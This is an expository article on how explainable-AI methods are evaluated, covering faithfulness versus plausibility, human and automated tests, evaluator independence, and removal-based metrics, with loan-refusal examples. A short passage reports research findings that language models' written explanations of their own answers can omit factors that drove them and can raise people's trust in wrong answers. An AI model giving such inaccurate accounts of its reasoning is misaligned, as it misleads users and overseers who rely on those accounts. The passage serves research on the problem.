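# Evaluating Explainable AI Methods and the Role of Independent Evaluators

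## What is being evaluated, and by whom

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why an AI system produced a particular output. People want such explanations because current systems such as deep neural networks turn an input into an output through millions of numbers learned from data, and nobody can read those numbers as reasons. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which are separate procedures that examine a model and return an explanation, such as a ranked list of factors, a coloured image or a sentence of text. Evaluating these explanations is now a large research subject in itself. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to score explanations by computer, drew on 362 publications.

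Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its model scored the application too low. The bank then runs an explanation method, which ranks low savings as the top factor, and sends the applicant a letter giving low savings as the reason. Checking whether the savings figure really lowered the score is a test of faithfulness, which means how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual behaviour (many papers call this fidelity). One can also check whether the letter helps the applicant understand the decision better or act more sensibly. This is a test of usefulness, meaning how much an explanation improves what a person understands, decides or does.

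US law bears on both questions. A creditor who turns someone down must state the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) identifies two purposes behind the duty. One is to discourage discrimination, which fails if a lender can give an innocuous reason for a decision based on a protected characteristic. The other is to let applicants correct errors in their records or improve those records. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stated in 2022 that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation, but the duty remains.

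An explanation can serve one of the two purposes but not the other, even when the arithmetic is correct. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency independently adds 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common method splits joint effects evenly, so it assigns 2 points to each member of the pair, and a letter with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the bank had recorded that figure wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

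Explaining a refusal also involves choosing whom to compare the applicant with. The official guidance describes comparisons with people at or just above the passing score, and also with all applicants. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that these comparisons serve different purposes, and that the reasons can change with the comparison even when the applicant's record and the model stay the same.

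### The forms an explanation can take

The letter about savings probably began as a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. For a loan, the parts are the entries on the form. For a photograph, they are pixels or regions, and the method usually displays the numbers as a heatmap over the picture. A rationale selects only the parts that supposedly mattered, such as three words in a film review, and gives them no numbers. People often make a rationale by keeping the top few entries of an attribution.

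A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the outcome. For instance, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had another $2,000 in savings. The less familiar semi-factual describes a change that would have made no difference. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) uses the example of an invented applicant with four existing loans, whose bank could tell her that it would have rejected her even if she had only two.

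Some methods train a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the large one, and a person studies the simpler model instead. Other methods describe what the model's internal parts do, sometimes using a language model to write the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a description needs a check that could refute it, since otherwise almost any text would pass as an explanation.

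Language models also explain their own answers. A user can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and many newer models write out pages of working before they answer. This text does not necessarily match the model's computation, and *State over Tokens* (2025) collects findings that it can omit factors that affected the answer. Still, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of themselves help others, on average, to predict what the models will do. However, about 7% of the explanations from the most advanced models led every predictor in the experiment to the wrong answer.

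When developers build one form of explanation on top of another, it matters which one a test evaluates. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a language model turned feature attributions into a letter to a rejected loan applicant. The letter gives the likelihood of credit risk as 70%, against a threshold of 25%, and lists the length of the loan as the strongest factor, followed by a low checking balance. The paper rates the letter as fully faithful because it correctly reports the factors' values, directions and order. This rating compares the letter only with the attributions, so a letter can repeat the attributions' errors about the model and still be rated fully faithful.

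### Why looking at an explanation is not enough

Readers who check an explanation by asking whether it makes sense are judging its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Most readers would accept the letter, for example, because low savings make sense as a reason to refuse a loan. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because someone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation.

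They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A judge shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, may mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasoning and act on it. Language models make this worse because they are good at producing fluent text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reviews studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

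Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with an image classifier that labels a photograph as a bird. The model may be sound or flawed, and in either case the heatmap explaining its label may be faithful or unfaithful, but the viewer sees only the heatmap.

| Model | Heatmap | What the viewer sees | Where judging by looks leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | The bird lights up | To the right conclusion |
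| Flawed | Unfaithful | The bird lights up | To trust in a model that uses the wrong evidence |
| Flawed | Faithful | The background lights up | The viewer may blame the heatmap and miss a real fault |
| Sound | Unfaithful | The background lights up | The viewer may blame a model that works |

Dembinsky and colleagues say that judging a heatmap by its looks leads to the truth only when the model is sound and the heatmap is faithful. A viewer who blames the model for every odd heatmap will sometimes be right, but only by luck, because a bad explanation method could have produced the same picture. A sensible-looking heatmap from a flawed model is arguably more dangerous, because people have little reason to investigate a picture that shows what they expected.

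Experiments support the separation. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) trained image models in a controlled setting with a misleading shortcut, and found that neither plausible explanations nor resistance to the shortcut reliably indicated fidelity. One training technique made models more resistant to the shortcut, but the measured fidelity of their explanations fell.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would, by design, give a false account of the model. A rise in users' performance therefore cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that any explanation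 simplifies the model and loses something, so it makes more sense to measure how faithful an explanation is, for a given task or kind of input, than to expect a yes or no answer.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that much of the field relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation to replace it, and most later reviews use their scheme.

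The most demanding level tests explanations with real users on real tasks, such as doctors diagnosing patients with and without them. It requires experts' time, data from a working organisation and a careful design, but it directly tests whether explanations help people do the task. The result can still depend on details of the set-up. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review online purchases and reported that the explanations improved their accuracy. However, half of the purchases were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see, and every mistake counted equally. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues worked with the same analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), but made 15% of the purchases fraudulent, as in the analysts' real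 workload, and measured the money lost through wrong decisions across 500 purchases in each condition. They found no evidence that the explanations helped. Three analysts are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the earlier gain did not reappear under more realistic conditions.

A cheaper level uses lay people and simple tasks. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, work out what would have to change for the model to give a different answer, or predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. The last task tests simulatability, which is how well someone who has the explanation can predict what the model will do. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran five conditions with 25 people in each and paid every participant $3 plus a bonus of up to $2, for a total of at most $625. Worryingly, when the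 AI was right exactly half of the time, participants accepted 57.3% of its answers if they saw only the answers, and 66.0% if they also read an argument in the answer's favour.

The weakness of this level is that results on the simple task may not carry over to the real one. Few people need to predict a model's output in their work, and Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which success at doing so did not indicate whether the same explanations helped people with an actual decision. Asking which explanation people prefer is weaker still, since they may prefer one only because it sounds plausible.

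The cheapest level of evaluation involves no people. A program scores the explanation by a formula, for example by removing the supposedly important inputs and recording how much the output changes. It can repeat this for thousands of explanations for little more than the cost of computing time. The meaning of the score depends on what the formula is a proxy for. Doshi-Velez and Kim treated such formulas as proxies for human understanding. They considered the formulas most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them, but also allowed their use for immature methods and in cases where human testing would be unethical.

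For usefulness, the three levels form a ranking, with formulas at the bottom as a poor substitute for people. Dembinsky and colleagues call human testing the gold standard for this purpose. The ranking does not hold for faithfulness. If Jacovi and Goldberg are correct that human judgement measures plausibility, then replacing a formula with a panel of experts' opinions makes a test of faithfulness worse. A claim that an explanation is both true and helpful therefore needs at least two kinds of evidence.

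Researchers seldom test explainable AI methods on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database for work on explainable AI, found 18,254 papers, and identified tests on people in 128 of them (0.7%). That share is probably too low, because the search looked for certain phrases in titles and abstracts and would miss user studies described in other words. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at about one in five. Even by that higher estimate, most methods reach the public before anyone has checked that they help.

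### Who does the judging

Most evaluations come from the people who built the method. Developers know it best and have the code, but they also have a paper to publish or a product to sell. Among the human studies that Suh and colleagues read, some asked participants to choose between the authors' explanation and an alternative full of grammatical errors or logical flaws. Many of the studies did not disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors. These problems can arise without bad faith, because developers who expect a method to work tend to see evidence that it does.

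Funders and customers have different interests. DARPA, the US military's research agency, brought in a government laboratory as the evaluator for its explainable AI programme. A bank choosing a tool wants one that works on its own loans. Both have more reason than the developer to ask awkward questions, although an agency would also like its programme to succeed, and a bank might settle for explanations that only satisfy the regulator.

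An outside evaluator has neither built the method nor bought it. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes one such evaluation, in which the research organisation and two Stanford professors applied tools from seven technology companies, and several free ones, to a range of lending models. According to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a shorter paper from the same study, the evaluators judged the tools on fidelity, consistency and usability, which covers both questions that the loan letter raises.

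Many evaluations fall in between. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University conducted the second fraud study with employees of Feedzai, a fraud detection company. Their finding of no benefit gives some reassurance, but readers would still want to know about the affiliation. Readers therefore learn little from the label "independent" unless they also know who pays, who chooses the tests, who holds the answers, and what access the evaluator gets.

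Payment is a familiar threat to an evaluator's independence, because an evaluator who depends on the company being evaluated for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, discusses the risks of such "auditee pays" arrangements and possible alternatives.

The choice of tests can matter as much as money. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A vendor free to choose among these measures may well find one on which its own product scores best, and can report that score honestly.

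The answers are harder to check, because nobody knows the correct ones for a real lending model. An evaluator can build a model whose reasons are known in advance, which provides a ground truth, a correct answer against which to check the explanation. But the evaluator then has to keep the test cases from the developers, who could otherwise tune their methods to them. FinRegLab (2023) reports that evaluators can compare tools systematically without any ground truth. That makes secrecy less pressing, but it matters even more who chooses the tests.

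Evaluators can check only what their access allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists access to information as a requirement separate from the auditor's independence. In the loan case, the refused applicant has no stake in the tool's success, but she has only the letter, so she can judge only whether it sounds right. An auditor who can run invented applications through the bank's model can raise only the savings figure and see whether the score changes.

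## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

An auditor who raises only the savings figure and reruns the bank's model is testing faithfulness. In general, the evaluator records the model's score for an input, removes or alters the parts that the explanation marks as important, reruns the model, and compares the change in score with what the explanation implied. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) noted in *ERASER* that most automatic tests of faithfulness for text work this way, by erasing or altering words.

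An evaluator has to decide which parts of the input to alter, how many to alter at once, what to replace them with, and how large a change in the output to expect. These decisions can reverse a result even for a model with three yes/no features.

### Measuring the change

Let x be the input and s(x) the model's score for it, such as the probability that the model gives to its answer. DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures for rationales:

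- sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the selected features)
- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the selected features)

Sufficiency measures how much the model's score drops when the input contains only the rationale, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the rationale is removed from the input, so higher is better.

Suppose that a model has three features, A, B and C, which all equal 1 for the input in question. Removing a feature sets it to 0, and the score is

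s = 0.6·max(A, B) + 0.3·C

The term max(A, B) equals 1 if at least one of A and B is 1. A and B are therefore redundant, since either one alone adds the full 0.6. The full input scores 0.9.

| Rationale | Score with only these features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
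| {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| {A, C} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The two measures rank {A} and {C} in opposite orders. A on its own keeps most of the score, but removing A doesn't change the score because B is still there. The measures also rank the two longer rationales, {A, C} and {A, B}, in opposite orders. Keeping only {A, C} reproduces the full score, while removing {A, B} lowers the score the most.

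A rationale that includes all three features would get the best possible value on both measures, so rationales should only be compared with others of similar length. When a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues either keep as many top-ranked words as people marked on average in the same dataset, or average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

Feature attributions allow a stricter test, because their numbers predict how far the score should fall. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as the expected squared gap between the predicted change and the observed one:

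infidelity = E[(I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is the alteration, and E is the average over the alterations the evaluator has chosen. In the example, I is 1 for each removed feature and 0 for the others, so I·φ is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Two possible sets of attributions for A, B and C are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0, 0.3).

| Features removed | Actual fall in score | Fall predicted by (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | Fall predicted by (0, 0, 0.3) |
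|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the even attribution has an infidelity of (0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.06, and the other has 0. If the evaluator removes all three at once, the even attribution has 0 and the other has 0.36. If the evaluator gives all seven possible removals equal weight, the even attribution has 0.05 and the other has 0.10.

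Redundancy causes this reversal too. Removing A or B alone changes nothing, so each would need an attribution of 0. Removing both lowers the output by 0.6, so their attributions would also need to add up to 0.6. No list of three numbers can satisfy both conditions, so any attribution for this model must be wrong about some removals, and the choice of alterations determines which errors count.

Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. When features are removed one at a time, the attribution with the lowest infidelity comes from occlusion, which removes each feature separately and records the change. In the example, that attribution is (0, 0, 0.3). With a particular weighting over sets of features, the best attribution consists of Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. In the example, these are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). For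 very small changes to single features, the best attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to each feature. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength of their measure, since it unites many methods under one formula. It is also a warning for evaluators, because their choice of alterations can determine which method scores best.

Deletion and insertion curves use only an explanation's ranking of the features. For deletion, the evaluator removes features from the most important down and plots the score after each step. The score should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For insertion, the evaluator starts from an empty input, or a blurred copy if the input is a photograph, and restores the features in the same order. For this curve, a larger area is better. In the example, the order A, C, B gives an area of 0.65 on both curves, while A, B, C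 and C, A, B give 0.55 on both. So A, C, B is the best ranking for insertion and the worst for deletion. Insertion works best when the evaluator restores one of the redundant pair and then a different feature, whereas in deletion the score does not fall until both of the pair are removed.

These reversals also occur with real models, although less neatly. DeYoung and colleagues scored three ways of ranking words on seven text datasets. One used gradients, and another used attention, the weights that a model places on each word as it combines them. The third, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple formula to the results. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets but lost on sufficiency in five. Those five losses were only 0.009 to 0.015, so they may mean little. LIME came first on both measures in six of the seven datasets. It may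 suit these tests because they also alter the input.

DeYoung and colleagues included random rankings for comparison. In one of the datasets, where the task is to check factual claims, attention and the random ranking both scored 0.122 on sufficiency. Without that baseline, a reader could easily have mistaken 0.122 for a modest success.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All of these measures run the model on damaged inputs. A photograph with grey patches or a sentence with half its words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and models can behave erratically on such inputs. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. When the score falls, the evaluator cannot be sure whether the model has lost evidence it relied on or is reacting to a strange input.

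Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. An image classifier that was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell to 0.5% accuracy when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. A new model trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information a classifier needs had survived, and most of the first model's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures.

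They also built a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features carried information, and ranked those 4 last, which is the worst possible ranking. When they deleted features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly. An evaluator who looked only at the deletion curve would have rated this ranking as good.

It is less obvious why a model's unfamiliarity with the altered inputs should count against the test. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that for a single trained model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the change in output. A model familiar with such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model from the one being tested.

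Hase and colleagues think the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the model's behaviour depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers its training started from. In their example, a model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and an evaluator tests an explanation by replacing the word with a blank marker that never appeared in training. The model's output for the marker cannot come from the data, so any measure that uses that output partly reflects chance.

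The three-feature model shows the same thing if A and B were always equal in the training data. A second model with the score 0.6·A + 0.3·C would then agree with the first on every training example. But removing A lowers the second model's score by 0.6 and leaves the first model's score unchanged, so the rationale {A} has a comprehensiveness of 0.6 for the second model and 0 for the first. Both models fit the training data equally well, so chance may have decided which one training produced. The test describes each model correctly, but only on an input that never occurs in practice.

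To make damaged inputs familiar to the model, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every example during training, with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and the models handled missing words much better. Hase and colleagues also compared several ways of removing words and found that some produce stranger inputs than others, but the change in training helped far more than the choice of removal method. This remedy has to be applied before the model goes into use, so an auditor who receives a bank's finished model can only test it as it is.

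### Removing features and retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different answer called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in a dataset and replaces the top-ranked share with an average colour. The evaluator then trains a new model from scratch on the altered images and tests it on images altered in the same way. If its accuracy drops sharply, the method must have found pixels that carried important information.

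The popular basic methods, including gradients and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one), did no better than a random choice of pixels and often did worse. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than chance. Both compute attributions for many noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these attributions, while VarGrad takes their variance.

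Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. They considered this test much weaker at telling methods apart and put it in their supplement. However, its results differ greatly from the main results for ImageNet.

| Ranking method | Accuracy after removing the top 90% of pixels (lower is better) | Accuracy after keeping only the top 10% (higher is better) |
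|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Gradients | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (with gradients) | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad (with gradients) | 10.4% | 53.4% |

Integrated Gradients is the worst of these five for removal and the best for keeping, and VarGrad is the reverse. On all three image collections that Hooker and colleagues used, the basic methods beat random choice at picking a tenth of the pixels to keep, so the finding that these methods are no better than chance applies only to removal. Much of this is probably because neighbouring pixels contain similar information. Keeping scattered pixels preserves a rough impression of the whole picture, while removing them leaves their neighbours in place. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two methods that did best at removal tended to remove whole objects.

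The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the result is still informative, because inputs whose removal hurts a new model very probably mattered to the old one. That is reasonable when accuracy falls, but steady accuracy is much weaker evidence about the original model. For example, the model that scores 0.6·A + 0.3·C ignores B, which always equals A in the data. If the evaluator deletes A everywhere and retrains, the new model will use B instead and perform just as well, so A will appear not to matter even though the original model relied on it for most of its score. This result would not help an applicant understand why the original model refused her.

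Hooker and colleagues suggest removing features in several steps and watching for a sudden fall in accuracy when the last copy of some information is removed. They concede that ROAR can fail outright for simple rules of the form "A or D", where a random ranking of features may appear better than a perfect one. ROAR also requires a lot of computation, since their experiments involved 540 altered datasets and five training runs on each. Hase and colleagues note that ROAR evaluates large sets of explanations together, so it cannot show whether a particular explanation is faithful.

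Retraining also creates new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a method removes exactly the bird from every bird photograph, the new model can learn to recognize birds from the shape of the hole.

The shape of the removed area strongly affects ROAR results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that its own method scored slightly below two others on ROAR, and that smoothing its heatmaps almost closed the gap. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) examined this effect systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring a finished heatmap cannot add information about the model, because the blurring operation has no access to it. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81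 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on a later variant called ROAD.

Song and colleagues trace this to a bias towards solid blocks. On a set of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels and retraining left accuracy at 71%, while removing one random rectangle of the same area cut it to 28%. Neither choice used any knowledge of the model. Some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore come from the shape of the regions they pick, although Song and colleagues found that the benefit of blurring varied with the dataset and the method.

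They also construct an extreme case with two pixels, where the correct label always equals the first pixel. The original heatmap ranks whichever pixel the model is supposed to rely on first, so it carries information about the model. A crude rule replaces it with a heatmap that always ranks the first pixel first. ROAR scores improve because the pixel that determines the label is now always deleted first, even though the new heatmap is identical for every model. A method can therefore score well on ROAR by locating useful information in the data, whether or not the model uses it.

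### Faithful to which claim?

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness still disagree when every input is in distribution and no model is retrained. To explain why, Shanklin and colleagues break a measure of faithfulness into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the evaluator sets against the original. The assessment rule specifies which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation combines the results into one number. They call the combined formula the faithfulness functional, and show that it can express eight published measures without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

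| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | None needed |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score falls | None needed |
| Insertion curve | Features restored in ranked order | The score is high | Average over the steps |
| Infidelity | Alterations drawn at random from a chosen set | The squared gap between predicted and actual change is small | Average |
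| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, replaced | The change is paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |

ROAR does not fit into this scheme, because it alters the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. A faithful explanation is an accurate one, but accuracy requires a definite claim, and most explanations do not contain one. In the three-feature example, the rationale {A} is true if it means that A was enough to support most of the score, but false if it means that the score depended on A. Likewise, (0, 0, 0.3) correctly lists what happens when each feature is removed separately, and (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) is a fair way to divide up the total. Neither can be called more faithful until someone specifies what the explanation is meant to describe.

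Their own proof of disagreement uses a four-feature model and three attributions. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first. In that model, one feature matters greatly when the others are present but contributes little in a smaller group. So redundancy is only one of the feature interactions that can make the measures disagree.

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish this diagnosis from two others. One is that researchers hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, and the other is that they measure one agreed quantity with different amounts of error. The diagnosis is closer to the case of a thermometer reading and a wind-chill figure, which can differ on the same cold day without either being wrong because they describe different things. Two thermometers that disagree about the temperature of a room would be an example of error.

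Shanklin and colleagues include a measure in their scheme only if it judges an explanation solely by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. This condition largely guarantees their finding that all eight measures share a standard of accuracy, the model's behaviour on such inputs. It also excludes the rival view that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation. They do limit their conclusion to behavioural tests of attributions and rationales, and the three-feature example supports it within those limits. The formula in that example gives the model's score for every possible input, yet the measures still disagree.

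### What the letter to a refused applicant has to claim

If the explanation's purpose has to supply the missing claim, a legal duty to explain is a good place to look for that claim. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related entries, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The letter names the factors with the largest shares.

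Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure, though not designed to test faithfulness, ranks letters of equal length exactly as one particular measure would. That measure replaces sets of the applicant's factors with the reference values and checks whether the score improves more when the set contains more of the factors in the letter. This match reveals the procedure's hidden choices, so the law can then be applied to them.

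The setting guides the choice of reference profile more than it guides the other choices. A refusal letter explains why the bank turned the applicant down instead of approving her, which suggests comparing her with someone who only just passed. One of the two methods in the official guidance does this, and the comparison also shows her where she fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, with every entry at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction.

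The choice of reference applicant can change the main reason given in the letter. Suppose a model adds 0.1 risk points for every $1,000 less in savings than the reference applicant has, and 0.2 for every year less of credit history. The applicant has $2,000 in savings and three years of history. Compared with a borderline applicant who has $3,000 and nine years, her savings add 0.1 points and her history adds 1.2. Compared with a strong applicant who has $30,000 and twelve years, her savings add 2.8 points and her history adds 1.8. The main reason changes from history to savings, although she and the model are the same in both cases. The case for using the borderline profile is good but not conclusive, because the other method in the guidance compares her with the average of all applicants.

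The law does not settle how to treat factors that act together. Shapley values divide a joint effect among the factors, which avoids counting it twice. But as the earlier example of a short credit history and heavy credit use showed, this can leave both factors out of the letter even when correcting either would help the applicant most. One might conclude that the letter should rank factors by the effect of correcting each one separately.

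Shanklin and colleagues show that this rule also fails in a case with the same structure as the three-feature model. Suppose A, B and C are adverse entries on the applicant's record, and either A or B is enough to trigger a penalty of 0.6 in her risk score. Correcting only one of them leaves the penalty in place, so the rule gives both a value of 0. A letter with room for one reason therefore names C and omits both entries behind two-thirds of her score. The official interpretation forbids a lender to leave out a principal reason, but it does not explain how to identify one when two factors share an effect. It also does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her, so the letter need not mention the interaction between A and B.

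Shanklin and colleagues' case study gives good grounds for one choice and sets out the considerations on both sides of another. It leaves two of the three components, the assessment rule and the aggregation, largely unexamined and defers them to later work, so a lender could not yet derive a complete test from it. Outside evaluators who have tested commercial lending tools used other criteria.

### Disagreement and unreliability

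Other researchers draw a harsher conclusion from the same disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote a study of fidelity measures that found some of them "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite work that applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for heatmaps and found that the measures do not all capture the same notion of fidelity. There are also many measures to choose from. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures in their review into 41 groups, and large comparisons of metrics are now a research topic in themselves.

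Disagreement between metrics does not by itself show that they are unreliable. In the three-feature example, the model is fully known and there is no noise, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness each correctly measure a property of the model. An evaluator who averaged the two scores would get a number with no clear interpretation.

But differences of purpose cannot explain some of the evidence in this area. Whatever an explanation is taken to claim, a measure of its faithfulness should not improve when someone blurs the heatmap, or depend on the random numbers used to start training. To find such faults, an evaluator has to fix the claim and the comparisons first, then check whether the ranking of explanations stays the same under changes that should be irrelevant. Checking whether the ranking is also correct requires tests with known answers built in beforehand.

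The value that replaces a removed feature is a harder case, and Shanklin and colleagues allow that it may or may not be part of the claim being tested. For a refused applicant, the reference profile is part of the claim because it specifies whom she fell short of. But hardly anyone who reads a heatmap of a photograph has a view on whether the missing pixels should be grey or blurred, so if that choice changes which heatmap scores best, it is better to treat the change as a fault in the test.

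## Testing explanation methods against known answers

An evaluator can check whether a method's explanations are correct by building a case with a known answer and seeing whether the method finds it. In the simplest case, the evaluator replaces all of a model's learned parameters with random numbers. The explanation of how the model classifies a photograph should then change.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), after noticing that some heatmaps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture. An edge detector uses only the picture, so its output doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

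### Replacing what the model has learned

The evaluator uses the trained network to make a heatmap of a picture. They then replace the learned numbers, or weights, in the layer nearest the output with random ones. They make a new heatmap of the same picture and measure how similar the two are. They continue layer by layer until the whole network is random. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and repeated the test on smaller networks.

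Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its heatmaps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation heatmaps together, also failed.

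Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorized the training images, with over 95% accuracy, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for such a network, much as it would for one trained on the correct labels.

The result for Integrated Gradients, and for the simpler gradient times input method, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, depended on how the evaluator compared the heatmaps. To see why, suppose a picture has six pixels, three blank (0) and three in a pen stroke (1), and the model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. Gradient times input then gives each pixel its weight times its value, so the blank pixels always get 0. The trained weights for the stroke are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the random replacements are 0.8, −0.5 and −0.2.

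Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The correlation between the two heatmaps is −0.03 if the evaluator keeps the minus signs, but 1 if the evaluator ignores them, because the heatmaps then rank the pixels identically. When signs are ignored, the correlation is at least 0.74 for any set of non-zero random weights, because the stroke always outranks the blank pixels.

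The same thing happened with Inception v3. With signs, the correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but without signs it stayed much higher, and the bird was still visible in the heatmap after several stages. The fairer comparison depends on which version users see, and heatmaps that show only the strength of each pixel's influence are the unsigned version, which fails the test.

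### Objections to the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of pictures could have caused the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network should rely on the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it too because there is nothing else in the picture. The two heatmaps can then look alike even if the explanation method works properly.

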